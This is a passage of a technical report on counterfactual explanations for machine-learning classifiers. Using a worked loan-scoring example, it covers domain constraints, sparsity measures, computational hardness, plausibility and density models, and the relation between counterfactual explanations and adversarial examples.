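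| another feature's value after the change | a patient can have heart surgery only once medicine has controlled their blood pressure |

For the loan, suppose the applicant wants to stay with an employer who pays at most £35,000, and has £3,000 of savings to put towards the debt. The best score the applicant can reach today is 35 − 14 + 6 = 27, so a domain limited to what is possible today contains no counterfactual. A domain that also includes whatever the applicant could reach within a year contains exactly one, with an income of 35, a debt of 7 and 3 years in the job, which scores exactly 30. This counterfactual is very different from "an income of £44,000", although the lender's rule and the applicant's present record are the same.

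Plausibility and actionability both exclude useless suggestions, but a counterfactual can meet one requirement without the other. The survey gives the example of a PhD student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa to attend a conference. Some students from other countries with a similar academic record and field of study may well get the visa, so a counterfactual with a different birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a series of possible actions can take someone to a combination of features so unusual that the model cannot classify it with confidence.

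An experiment with several search methods shows how much the two can differ. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, counted how many counterfactuals obeyed the rule that a person's age cannot fall. The table gives the results for two of their four datasets, Folktables and Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. FACE looks for paths through well-populated regions of the data; DiCE, a Python library, generates varied counterfactuals; and FCx is the method they propose.

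| Method | Age rule obeyed, Folktables | Age rule obeyed, Adult |
|---|---|---|
| FACE | 4% | 32% |
| DiCE | 8% | 12% |
| FCx | 91% | 75% |

None of FACE's counterfactuals for Folktables was an outlier by the density measure used, yet 96% of them made the person younger. The data contain plenty of younger people, so a search that only checks whether an input looks realistic does not exclude these counterfactuals.

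FCx does better because its training adds a penalty for breaking the rule. The penalty only discourages violations, and on Adult a quarter of its counterfactuals still lowered the person's age. Markou and colleagues are stricter about features that nobody can change, such as race, and copy the person's value into every counterfactual. A program could treat age almost as strictly by rejecting any candidate younger than the person, which seems better than relying on a penalty.

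People who know the subject can write some of the rules, such as the rule that anyone who gains a higher level of education must also get older. For the remaining features, FCx uses an algorithm that infers from the data which features influence one another. These inferred links are less certain than the rule about age, so it is better to penalize counterfactuals that violate them than to forbid those counterfactuals.

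The fourth layer, which limits the domain to inputs a person can reach, is right for explanations meant for recourse. An explanation meant to help people contest a decision should also allow changes to features they cannot alter, such as the PhD student's birthplace or the race of Kenji, the rejected job applicant in Huang and Grote's example.

### Pixels, regions and words

The choice of the unit of change largely determines the domain. The entries on the form are the obvious units for a loan application, but photographs and web pages have no obvious ones.

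A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has a number of possible versions that is 1,889 digits long. All of them satisfy domain-consistency, and nearly all look like random noise. Limits on each feature's values, which ruled out a race of 0.3 in the law-school experiment, therefore do almost nothing to exclude unrealistic images. Wachter and colleagues noted that changes too small for people to notice can completely alter how a network classifies an image, and suggested that the altered images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original input. At the time, they thought that counterfactuals for images would not be reliable until researchers could better describe what real images have in common.

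Karimi and colleagues mention two units larger than the pixel. One is the superpixel, a region of neighbouring pixels that the program changes together. An image with 50 regions, each either kept or blanked out, has about 10¹⁵ versions, far fewer than if each pixel could change separately. The explanation can also refer to a recognisable part of the picture. However, the program has to fill a blanked region with something, and real photographs don't have a grey patch in the middle of a face.

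The other unit is a number in a learned representation. One neural network compresses each input into a short list of numbers, and a second network turns the list back into a complete input. The search changes the list instead of the input itself, and the second network tends to produce something like its training examples. FCx does this with personal records. The drawback is that a number in the list may not stand for anything with a name. Changing one number may alter the lighting, the background and the expression on a face at once, so someone has to compare the two pictures to work out the explanation.

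Text requires similar choices about the domain. Programs often represent a word as a list of numbers, and a search that changes those numbers freely can end at a point that represents no word, which is the same kind of error as a race of 0.3. Martens and Provost avoided this in their work on web pages by only allowing the search to remove words. Every counterfactual is then the original page with some words missing, so the search cannot invent a word or a value.

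Wachter and colleagues objected that this approach doesn't easily extend to adding words. A search that only removes words can't find a counterfactual that depends on a word the text lacked. Suppose a classifier rejects every job application that doesn't mention Python. Removing words can't reverse a rejection, so the search finds nothing, although "If you had mentioned Python, we would have invited you" is short and correct.

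### Who sets the limits

In practice, the domain often depends on settings the user chooses when running a program. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) describes software for explaining automated decisions, including those of systems built from hand-written rules. Such systems may have no training data from which to infer a range, so the user has to give a lower and an upper limit for every numerical feature and a list of values for every categorical one. The user can base the limits on knowledge of the subject, the model's documentation or any available training data.

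Users of Geada and colleagues' program can also name features that must stay the same. The program treats this as a hard constraint, which every acceptable answer has to satisfy. A short distance and few changes are soft constraints, which only affect how the program ranks the acceptable answers.

According to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base*, DiCE lets the user specify a permitted range for each feature and a list of features to vary. By default, the ranges come from the training data and every feature may vary, including age and race if the data contain them. A user could prevent DiCE from suggesting that people become younger by running it separately for each person, with the minimum age set to that person's own.

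The default range can change an explanation without anyone noticing. Suppose no past applicant in the lender's data earned more than £40,000. A search within that range can't return an income of 44, even though the form would accept it and the lender would approve the loan. On the usual scales, the nearest counterfactual becomes an income of 40 with a debt of 8, at a distance of 1.5. The explanation would then give the applicant two changes instead of one, only because no past applicant had earned more.

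A range for each feature also covers only the first two layers of the domain. Ranges can limit income to 0–200 and time in the job to 0–50, but they cannot exclude the combination of zero income and 10 years in a paid job. A lender who uses only ranges has to check every counterfactual for such combinations before sending it out.

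## Sparsity: how few features should change

The rejected applicant would have got the loan with an income of £44,000. An income of £37,000, a debt of £8,000 and 3 years in the job would also have been enough. The second counterfactual needs only half the pay rise, but it changes three features instead of one.

Sparsity is the number of features that an explanation changes, and an explanation that changes fewer features is sparser. DFKI's catalogue of measures separates sparsity from proximity, which depends on how much the features change.

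### Counting changes, adding them and squaring them

The number of changed features is also called the L0 distance. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. The table compares five counterfactuals for the applicant, using the same scales as before: 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job.

| Counterfactual | L0 | L1 | L2 |
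|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Debt 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 7 years in the job | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Income 37, debt 6.5 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| Income 37, debt 7.76, 2.84 years | 3 | 1.68 | 0.99 |

By L0 the first three tie. By L1 the nearest counterfactual is an income of 44 alone, and by L2 it is the last one, which changes everything a little. (If the form takes only whole numbers, the nearest by L2 is the one in the opening example, with an income of 37, a debt of 8 and 3 years in the job.)

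Under L1, each unit of change adds the same amount to the distance, however much the counterfactual has already changed that feature. One unit of income (£10,000) adds 10 points to the score, one unit of debt reduction adds 8, and one unit of time in the job adds 6. The smallest change that gains 14 points is therefore to increase income alone, because it adds the most points per unit.

With squaring, a small change adds almost nothing to the total, and each further increase adds more than the last. Lowering the income from 44 to 43 reduces its squared change from 1.96 to 1.69, a drop of 0.27. To regain the lost point, the debt has to fall by £500, which adds only 0.016. Further exchanges of this kind keep reducing the total until the three changes are in the same proportion as the points they bring per unit, 10 to 8 to 6. That happens at 0.7, 0.56 and 0.42 units, which gives the last row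 of the table.

Wachter and colleagues chose the L1 distance partly because an explanation with few changes is easier to communicate. In their law-school experiment, the explanations for the five students made 12 changes in total when the distance used squared changes, scaled by the standard deviation, with race fixed at 0 or 1. With the L1 distance, the explanations made 7 changes and did not change the grade averages. The difference may not be due to L1 alone, because they also switched the scale from the standard deviation to the MAD. In their diabetes experiment, which used L1 and had eight features, the three printed explanations changed one, one and two features.

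L1 encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it. When the search could not go above an income of £40,000, the nearest counterfactual by L1 changed both income and debt, although changing debt alone, to 3, would have been enough. A curved decision boundary can also make the nearest counterfactual change more features than necessary. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, cite tests by Mc Grath and colleagues in which many counterfactuals found with the MAD distance still changed more than four features.

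### Irreducible is not the same as smallest

The counterfactual with an income of 37 and a debt of 6.5 scores exactly 30. Undoing either change alone lowers the score to 23. Neither change can be dropped, so the set of changes is irreducible. However, it is not the smallest possible set, because a larger change in income alone would be enough.

Here, a set of changes is irreducible if dropping any one of them, while the others keep their new values, would undo the new outcome. If those values can also be adjusted, the applicant doesn't need to change both income and debt. Yes-or-no features have no values to adjust in this way, but an irreducible set can still be larger than necessary. Greg, the college applicant from an earlier example, would have been refused without the exam. He would also have been refused if he had lacked both his earlier application and his work experience. Both sets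 of changes are irreducible, but only the first, with a single change, is as small as possible.

Testing the changes one at a time does not always establish even irreducibility. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when an odd number of switches are on. All the switches start off, and an explanation turns on three. Undoing any one of these changes restores the original "no", because two switches are still on, so every change looks necessary. But turning on just one switch would have been enough to get a "yes". The lender's rule doesn't have this problem, because undoing a helpful change can only lower the score.

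### Ways to keep the number down

The most direct way is to put a price on each changed feature. Suppose the search minimises the squared L2 distance plus a fixed charge for every feature it changes:

| Charge per feature | Best counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Below 0.215 | Income 37, debt 7.76, 2.84 years |
| 0.215 to 0.765 | Income 38.5, debt 7.3 |
| Above 0.765 | Income 44 |

FCx, a method by Markou and colleagues, has a term of this kind in its objective. Karimi and colleagues describe a more general distance that combines L0, L1, L2 and the largest single change, each with its own weight. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, however, and few lenders would know whether 0.2 or 0.8 was right. A count of changed features is also awkward for gradient-based searches. For each feature, it jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change and is flat after that, so the search has no slope to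 follow. L1 has a slope, which helps explain its popularity as a substitute.

A hard limit on the number of changed features, such as one or two, avoids having to choose a penalty for each change. Karimi and colleagues note that the search can then minimise any other objective and still return a sparse answer. With a limit of one, even minimising the L2 distance leads to an income of 44. But a limit can also leave the search with nothing to return. The applicant who could reach only an income of 35, a debt of 7 and 3 years in the job within a year needs all three changes, so a limit of two would rule out the only counterfactual within reach.

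Other methods find a counterfactual first and thin it out afterwards. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, name Growing Spheres and LORE as methods that turn to sparsity only after they have dealt with distance. A simple way to thin out a counterfactual is to restore the original values one by one, keeping each restoration that doesn't undo the new decision. The order matters. Suppose the search has found an income of 45, a debt of 5 and 5 years in the job, which scores 50:

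- Restoring the job and then the debt leaves an income of 45, with a score of 31.
- Restoring the income first leaves a debt of 5 and 5 years in the job, with a score of 35. Neither of these can then go back.

Both results are irreducible, but one changes twice as many features. The procedure also can shorten a counterfactual only if it lies past the decision boundary. The nearest counterfactual by L2 lies on the boundary, so restoring any of its three changed features brings back the rejection.

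#### Starting from a real person

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) works in the opposite direction, adding changes until the decision flips. It searches past records for the nearest person whom the classifier correctly put in another class, then copies that person's values into the applicant's record one feature at a time. In the version that aims for sparsity, each step copies the value that changes the score most.

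Suppose the nearest approved applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 6 and 5 years in the job. Copying only the income raises the score from 16 to 26, copying only the years in the job raises it to 25, and copying only the debt raises it to 24. NICE therefore copies the income first. Copying the years in the job as well would raise the score to 35, and copying the debt instead would raise it to 34, so NICE copies the years in the job and stops. The explanation is an income of 40 with 5 years in the job. It has two changes because the method can use only this neighbour's values, and the neighbour's income is £40,000 rather than £44,000.

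This procedure always succeeds if such a neighbour exists, because copying every feature produces the neighbour's own record. SEDC, which Martens and Provost introduced for web pages, uses a similar search on tabular data but copies the average or most common value of each feature. If a record made up entirely of these values is in the same class as the applicant's, SEDC may not find a counterfactual.

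Brughmans and colleagues compared ten methods, including four versions of their own method, NICE, on 40 public datasets. For each decision they ranked the methods by sparsity, with 1 as the best rank. The sparse version of NICE averaged about 1.4 for neural networks and 1.3 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The best competing method, SEDC, averaged 3.2 and 3.3. A method that found no counterfactual got the worst rank, so NICE ranked well partly because it always found one. SEDC found one for 78% of the neural networks' decisions and 72% of the random forests', and a method by Keane and Smyth that permits at most two changes found one for 63% and 48%.

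The comparison also helps in choosing between L1 and L2. Rankings by sparsity correlated at 0.83 to 0.85 with rankings by L1 and at 0.76 to 0.82 with rankings by L2. Methods that found no answer came last on every measure, which must have raised all of these correlations, but L1 still followed sparsity more closely.

#### Measuring from a reference point

*Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) develops a measure called the sparse explanation value. It uses a reference point, a typical member of the other class, such as that class's average. Each feature can either keep the person's value or take the reference value, which gives 2*ᵖ* combinations for *p* features. The sparse explanation value is the smallest number of features that must take the reference value to flip the decision.

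In their example, a classifier labels a person with a rented home, a loan of more than $10,000 and a high-school education as high risk. The reference is a homeowner with a loan under $5,000 and a master's degree. Changing "rent" to "own" is enough to make the risk low, so the sparse explanation value is 1. The first table in this report contains the same calculation for the loan applicant, with the average applicant as the reference. The value there is 1 at a cut-off of 20, 2 at the real cut-off of 30 and 3 at 40.

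The value depends on the person, the classifier and the reference. With a millionaire as the reference, the loan applicant's value at the real cut-off falls from 2 to 1. Sun and colleagues give the example of a 21-year-old with 3 years of credit history. A distant reference could lead to the advice that 15 years would change the decision, but hardly anyone that age has had credit since they were six.

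They propose using several references, one for each cluster of people in the other class, so that everyone has one fairly close by. For decision trees, every end point in the other class can serve as a reference, and the value then equals the smallest possible number of changes. They also train classifiers so that fewer people need long explanations, without losing accuracy. This is attractive because a search can find a short explanation only if one exists for that classifier.

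### How hard it is to find the fewest changes

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how long it takes to decide, given a classifier with yes-or-no features, an input and a number *k*, whether changing at most *k* of the input's features can change its class.

For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as the lender does, it is easy to find the fewest features to change. The program ranks the features by how many points each would gain if its answer changed, and changes the top *k*. If those changes aren't enough, no other set of *k* changes will be. Suppose an applicant is 8 points short, and changing each of five answers on a form would gain 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. The best single change gains 5 points and the best two gain 9, so the smallest number of changes that works is two.

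For a decision tree, the program counts the feature changes needed to reach the other class, working up from the leaves. A leaf in the other class counts as zero, and a leaf in the original class counts as infinity. At each question, the program compares the count from the branch that matches the applicant's real answer with the count from the other branch plus one, and keeps the smaller. The count at the top of the tree is the smallest number of features that must change, provided that no path tests the same feature twice.

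Finding the fewest changes is harder for neural networks because they can encode difficult puzzles. One such puzzle, called vertex cover, takes a set of points joined by lines and asks for the fewest points that touch every line. Vertex cover is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case, and such a method would give fast methods for thousands of other problems. A small neural network with an input for each point can output "yes" exactly when the chosen points touch every line. If the factual input chooses no points, the smallest set of changes that produces a "yes" solves the puzzle. Barceló and colleagues use vertex cover to prove that finding the fewest changes is NP-complete for neural networks, even those with only a few layers.

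*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the results since then. "Polynomial" in the table means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin.

| Classifier | One model | Several models combined | One model, plausible inputs only |
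|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Decision diagram | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Neural network | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last column assumes that a second neural network determines which inputs are plausible, and that network makes the problem hard even when the classifier is simple. The choice of distance can also affect the difficulty. For classifiers that give each input the majority class of its nearest recorded neighbours, finding the nearest counterfactual over continuous features takes polynomial time with L2 but is NP-complete with L1.

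Even approximate answers are hard to find. Artelt and colleagues consider the sum that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which combines the prediction error with the distance. They prove that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. Their proof covers neural networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, all with yes-or-no features. They suggest that researchers look for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the "best" one.

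These are again worst-case results, and they leave continuous features such as income largely unexplored. Checking that a proposed change works is still easy, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that confirming that no smaller change would work is co-NP-complete when the classifier is a logical formula. A lender with a complicated classifier should therefore be cautious about telling applicants that a change is the smallest that would have worked, though a lender using a linear rule or a single decision tree can check whether it is.

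### The case for few changes

The usual argument for sparsity is that people understand short explanations more easily. Brughmans and colleagues trace it to psychological research suggesting that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. That is a good reason not to list 30 changes, but it hardly favours one change over three, since both are within that limit.

Keane and Smyth offer a different reason. In experiments on how people learn to sort unfamiliar items into categories, people preferred items that differed in a single feature, because this made the categories easier to learn. On this basis Keane and Smyth call a counterfactual "good" if it changes at most two features. The preference had an exception, though, for people who knew that the features were connected. Most loan applicants do know that pay, debt and jobs are connected. Keane and Smyth also acknowledged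 that nobody had specifically tested the argument on explanations of AI systems, and Karimi and colleagues observed that the preference for sparsity was "not generally accepted". (Later experiments with people have a section of their own.)

Their illustration is an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. A man who weighs 80 kg has had six units in one hour on an empty stomach, and the app puts him over the limit. The table shows two people who were under it:

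| | The man | "Good" counterfactual | "Bad" counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | male | male | female |
| Stomach | empty | empty | full |
| Units | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |

The first explanation is clearly better, but sparsity is only one of its advantages. The second also changes the man's sex and triples his drinking time. A fairer comparison would have used a man who drank slightly less over a slightly longer time.

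A second argument is that few changes are easier to act on, because the person can concentrate on them. Laugel and colleagues give this as a reason for the popularity of sparsity. It would be convincing if all changes took similar effort, but counting changes ignores their size. Brughmans and colleagues point out that a raise of $200 and a raise of $10,000 are equally sparse. The loan applicant may be unable to get a raise of £14,000 but able to get one of £7,000, pay off £2,000 of debt and stay in the job for another year. The explanation with three changes would then be easier to act on than the one with a single change.

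The number of features that change can also differ from the number of actions a person takes. Moving to a new job that pays £50,000 is one action, but it changes both the income and the years in the job. If higher pay reduces debt, as in the earlier causal model, raising the income to £40,000 also lowers the debt to £8,000, so that counterfactual changes two features. "An income of £44,000" changes only one feature, but the applicant would have to borrow more to keep the debt at £10,000. Karimi and colleagues therefore distinguish a limit on the features that change from a limit on the variables a person acts on, and the second is surely the one to use for advice.

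The number of features changed also depends on how the lender divides up the form. Suppose the lender replaced the single entry for debt with £5,000 on a credit card and £5,000 on a car loan, and kept the same rule. Paying off £7,000 would then change two features instead of one. If the form asked for both monthly and yearly pay, every raise would change two features. A program that counts the columns of an encoded feature has the same problem. Counting the original entries removes the effect of the encoding, but the count still depends on the form's design.

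The strongest argument for sparsity is that unnecessary changes can mislead. "With an income of £44,000 and 3 years in the job, you would have got the loan" is true, but it suggests that the applicant needed the extra year. The applicant might then wait a year before asking for a raise that would have been enough immediately. But this argument only supports requiring an irreducible explanation, and the one with an income of 37 and a debt of 6.5 already is irreducible. It gives no reason to prefer one large change to two smaller ones that are both necessary.

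### How rarely real people differ in one or two features

Keane and Smyth also measured how often sparse counterfactuals occur among real records. In 20 public datasets, they paired each record with those in other classes and counted the features that differed. Fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features in every dataset except the blood-alcohol data, where 1.5% did. In a German credit dataset with 914 people and 20 features, 99.9% of about 177,000 pairs differed in at least five features.

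These figures understate how often a person can find a sparse counterfactual. Incomes of £30,000 and £30,001 were counted as different. More importantly, the figures give the share of pairs that are sparse, but each person needs only one suitable match among hundreds or thousands of candidates. In a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, the share of pairs with one or two differences rounded to zero. Yet when Keane and Smyth ignored differences of up to 2%, just over 20% of the abalone had at least one "good" counterfactual. The average across five datasets, with a tolerance of 1–2%, was about 11%.

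That still leaves most people without a real counterpart who differs from them in only one or two ways. They may still have a sparse counterfactual, since a program can change one number and run the classifier again. Keane and Smyth wanted to stay connected to real records, so they developed a method that reuses the pattern of differences between an existing pair of records.

Suppose a past applicant with an income of 31, a debt of 9 and 2 years in the job was rejected, and another who differed only in having an income of 43 was approved. The first closely resembles our applicant, so the method copies the income of 43 into our applicant's record. The resulting score of 29 is still a rejection, so the method tries the incomes of other approved applicants, starting with those most similar to our applicant. If one of them earns 46, the score becomes 32 and the search ends.

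On the five datasets, copying the values directly raised the share of cases with a "good" counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and trying further values raised it to almost 94%. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (Smyth and Keane, 2021) extends the approach to produce several different counterfactuals for each case. Every value in such a counterfactual comes from a real record, but the combination may never have occurred.

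## Consistency with the data, and the difference from adversarial examples

A "consistent" counterfactual explanation can mean at least five things:

| Consistent with | Requirement |
|---|---|
| the classifier | the counterfactual really changes the decision (validity) |
| the rules of the domain | it breaks no rule about which inputs can occur |
| the data | it resembles inputs that really occur (plausibility) |
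| other models | it stays valid after the lender retrains or replaces the classifier |
| other inputs | nearly identical applicants receive similar explanations |

"With an income of £44,000 you would have got the loan" changes the decision and breaks no rule. But if people who earn £44,000 almost never owe £10,000 after only 2 years in a job, the explanation describes an applicant unlike anyone who has had a loan. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) notes that classifiers tend to be less reliable where they have few examples, especially near a decision boundary, so an applicant who reaches such a profile may get the loan and then be unable to repay it.

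### Measuring plausibility

The simplest measure is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real input in the target class, but one unusual record can distort it. Suppose that only one of thousands of approved applicants has an income of 45, a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job. The counterfactual with an income of 44 is then only 0.1 away from a real approved record, so it looks very plausible, even though that record is unusual.

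*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) therefore averages the distance over a sample of the target class. But averaging can make an income that nobody earns look as plausible as a common one. If half of the approved applicants earn about £40,000 and half about £80,000, the average distance from an income of £60,000 is £20,000, the same as from an income of £40,000.

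The local outlier factor handles this case better. Roughly, it divides the distance between an input and its neighbours by the usual distance between those neighbours and their own neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a value well above 1 marks an outlier. If the incomes in each half lie about £500 apart, an income of £60,000 has a value of about 40.

A density model assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every possible record. Researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of that number with its sign reversed, so lower values indicate more plausible records. A record ten times as probable as another scores 2.3 lower. One such model, the kernel density estimate, places a small hump over each real record and adds up the humps. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, object that it works poorly with many features and with categorical ones such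 as occupation.

### Searching where the data are

Many methods use a second model to keep the search among realistic inputs. REVISE, C-CHVAE and FCx, for example, search the learned representation of a generative network. Such a network gives only approximate probabilities.

FACE evaluates the route to the counterfactual as well as the counterfactual itself. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. FACE treats each past record as a point and links points that are close together. In one version, the weight of a link is its length times the negative logarithm of the density at its midpoint. A link of length 1.4 through a region with a density of 0.1 has a weight of 1.4 × 2.3 = 3.2. Two links of length 1 through regions with a density of 0.5 have a total weight of only 2 ×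 0.69 = 1.4, so the longer route is better. FACE then finds the route with the lowest total weight to a record that is in the target class, has enough similar records around it and is classified with high confidence.

The points on such a route represent different people, and no one may ever have moved from one point to the next. FACE can therefore return a counterfactual that requires someone to become younger, as it often did in the earlier experiment. Users can delete links that break a rule, but someone has to supply the rules.

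Two methods from 2026 use a density model called a probabilistic circuit, which gives exact probabilities. In a simple circuit, the features are independent within each group of people, so the model multiplies their probabilities and then takes a weighted sum over the groups. Suppose that all past borrowers who repaid had 2 years in the job, an income of either 30 or 44, and a debt of either 3 or 10. In a cautious group, which makes up 60% of them, 30% earned 44 and 90% owed 3. In the other group, 90% earned 44 and 20% owed 3. The probability of an income of 44 with a debt of 10 is then

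0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.306.

PAR looks for the most probable record that changes the decision and obeys the rules. Because an exact search would be slow, Sabu and colleagues train a neural network to propose an answer directly. When they rewarded the network for plausibility but not for changing the decision, 87% of its answers were valid on a dataset about incomes, 18% on one about loan defaults and 5% on a German credit dataset. A record can therefore resemble those of accepted people and still be rejected.

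In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) draw several answers at random instead of seeking the most probable one. They first multiply each record's probability by e^(−cost), where the cost rises with the size of the changes and the number of features changed, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. The table shows the effect for the rejected applicant when the cost is simply the number of features changed.

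| Income and debt | Features changed | Share of those who repaid | Share after reweighting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 and 3 | 2 | 23% | 9% | approve |
| 44 and 10 | 1 | 31% | 31% | approve |
| 30 and 3 | 1 | 39% | 39% | approve |
| 30 and 10 | 0 | 7% | 21% | reject |

The method discards draws that the classifier rejects, groups the rest and reports one record from each group. A higher penalty per change favours smaller changes, but more of the draws then resemble the applicant's own record and are rejected too.

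On the German credit data, the method gave each person an average of 3.4 answers that changed different sets of features, with a mean negative log-likelihood of 19.5. An earlier method, LiCE, scored 22.4, and its ten answers nearly always changed the same features. DiCE scored 36.9 and gave under 1% of people an answer that was valid and obeyed the rules. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it draws its answers from the same circuit that scores them.

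### Justified counterfactuals

A classifier can also put an input in the target class because of a quirk unrelated to any real example. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large collection of decision trees. For someone with a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job, the new classifier approves incomes from £33,000 to £34,000 but rejects all others below £44,000. "With an income of £33,000 you would have got the loan" is then true, but it may depend on an isolated region of approvals that contains no real applicants.

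Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without leaving that class. To check this, they sample many inputs and look for a chain of small steps between the counterfactual and the training example.

Laugel and colleagues tested four datasets, one of them with two classifiers. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, meaning no farther away than the closest correctly classified example of another class. Most nearby counterfactuals were still justified, with the average unjustified share ranging from 0.05% for a dataset about iris flowers to 27% for one about reoffending. They then tried three search methods on inputs where the unjustified share was at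 least a quarter, and 63% to 100% of the counterfactuals these methods found were justified.

A justified counterfactual can still be very implausible. Under the lender's original formula, the approved inputs form a single connected region, so once the lender has correctly approved one real applicant, every counterfactual is justified, including the millionaire's record. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples meet their definition.

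### The same search as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually only slightly, to make a classifier misclassify it. For instance, researchers have 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labels a rifle. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares adversarial examples with counterfactual explanations. Both can be found by minimising the same kind of sum of prediction error and distance. Freiesleben quotes Wachter and colleagues' remark that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name".

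Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two searches give the same answer. For a linear score, with distance measured by L2, Wachter and colleagues' method and two well-known attacks can all produce the change

(shortfall / sum of the squared weights) × the weights.

The lender's weights are 1 for income, −2 for debt and 3 for years in the job, and their squares sum to 14. The applicant's shortfall is also 14, so in the form's own units the change is +1, −2 and +3. This gives an income of 31, a debt of 8 and 5 years in the job, with a score of 31 − 16 + 15 = 30. These figures are an explanation if the lender tells them to the applicant, but an attack if the applicant types them in, changing nothing but the form.

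Results were similar on real data. Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them and compared the rankings on datasets about income and bail. When an explanation method and an attack were of the same type, the correlation between their rankings was 0.90 or more. The correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 between C-CHVAE, which searches for realistic inputs, and two attacks that don't. The experiments all let every feature change and used the L2 distance. Explanations that keep some features fixed and change only a few of the others would probably look less like attacks.

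### Three proposed differences

Freiesleben imagines someone who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than they do. Suppose the lender's classifier adds 7 points for each pet because of a pattern in old records. The rejected applicant has no pets, so having two would raise the score from 16 to 30. "With two pets you would have got the loan" is true, but owning pets makes no sense as a reason to lend. This example is a useful test of three proposals for distinguishing counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples.

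Realism doesn't separate explanations from attacks. According to Freiesleben, Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples often describe impossible worlds, while counterfactuals should describe possible ones. An applicant with two pets is possible, so by this test the record is an explanation. But other researchers have pointed out that realistic attacks exist too, and the printed turtle is a real object. Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared C-CHVAE with a method for producing "natural" adversarial examples. They proved that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same networks and every feature may be changed.

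**Perceptibility.** An attacker usually wants the change to go unnoticed, whereas someone explaining a decision has to point it out. Freiesleben considers this a difference in presentation. The pets example fits that view, because the altered record would be the same whether the applicant added the pets to the form or the lender mentioned them in a letter.

**Whether the new class is wrong.** Freiesleben's own proposal is that the classifier must put an adversarial example in the wrong class, while it may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. The argument starts from a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. Such a classifier would still have counterfactuals, because if someone altered a 3 until it really was a 9, the classifier would correctly change its answer. It would have no adversarial examples, because nothing could fool it. The two therefore can't be the same thing. (Freiesleben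 adds a smaller difference, that a counterfactual must be the nearest alternative, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough.)

By this definition, whether the record with two pets is adversarial depends on whether the applicant would repay the loan. If the applicant would not repay, having two pets would not change that, so approval would be a mistake and the record is adversarial. If the applicant would have repaid all along, the original rejection was the mistake, so approval is correct and the record is not adversarial. The definition therefore distinguishes the two concepts, but it cannot be used to identify which inputs explain the classifier, because the classifier gives 7 points per pet in both cases. It is also hard to apply to loans, since nobody can observe whether a hypothetical applicant would repay.

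The record can still be an explanation even if it is adversarial. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes the classifier's "beliefs", which "need not reflect reality", and give the example of trusting someone more because they are a Capricorn. An applicant who learned that pets decided the case would have strong grounds to contest the decision. Freiesleben also considers misclassified counterfactuals useful for contesting decisions and finding faults in models.

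### Faithful and plausible explanations

Requiring plausibility can also hide a feature that the classifier uses, as the pets example shows. Suppose that only one in 200 past applicants listed any pets on the form. If pets are independent of the other features, having two pets adds at least 5.3 to the negative log-likelihood. A method that strongly favours probable records would leave the pets at zero and suggest a higher income. The explanation would be valid and plausible, but it wouldn't reveal that the lender gives points for pets.

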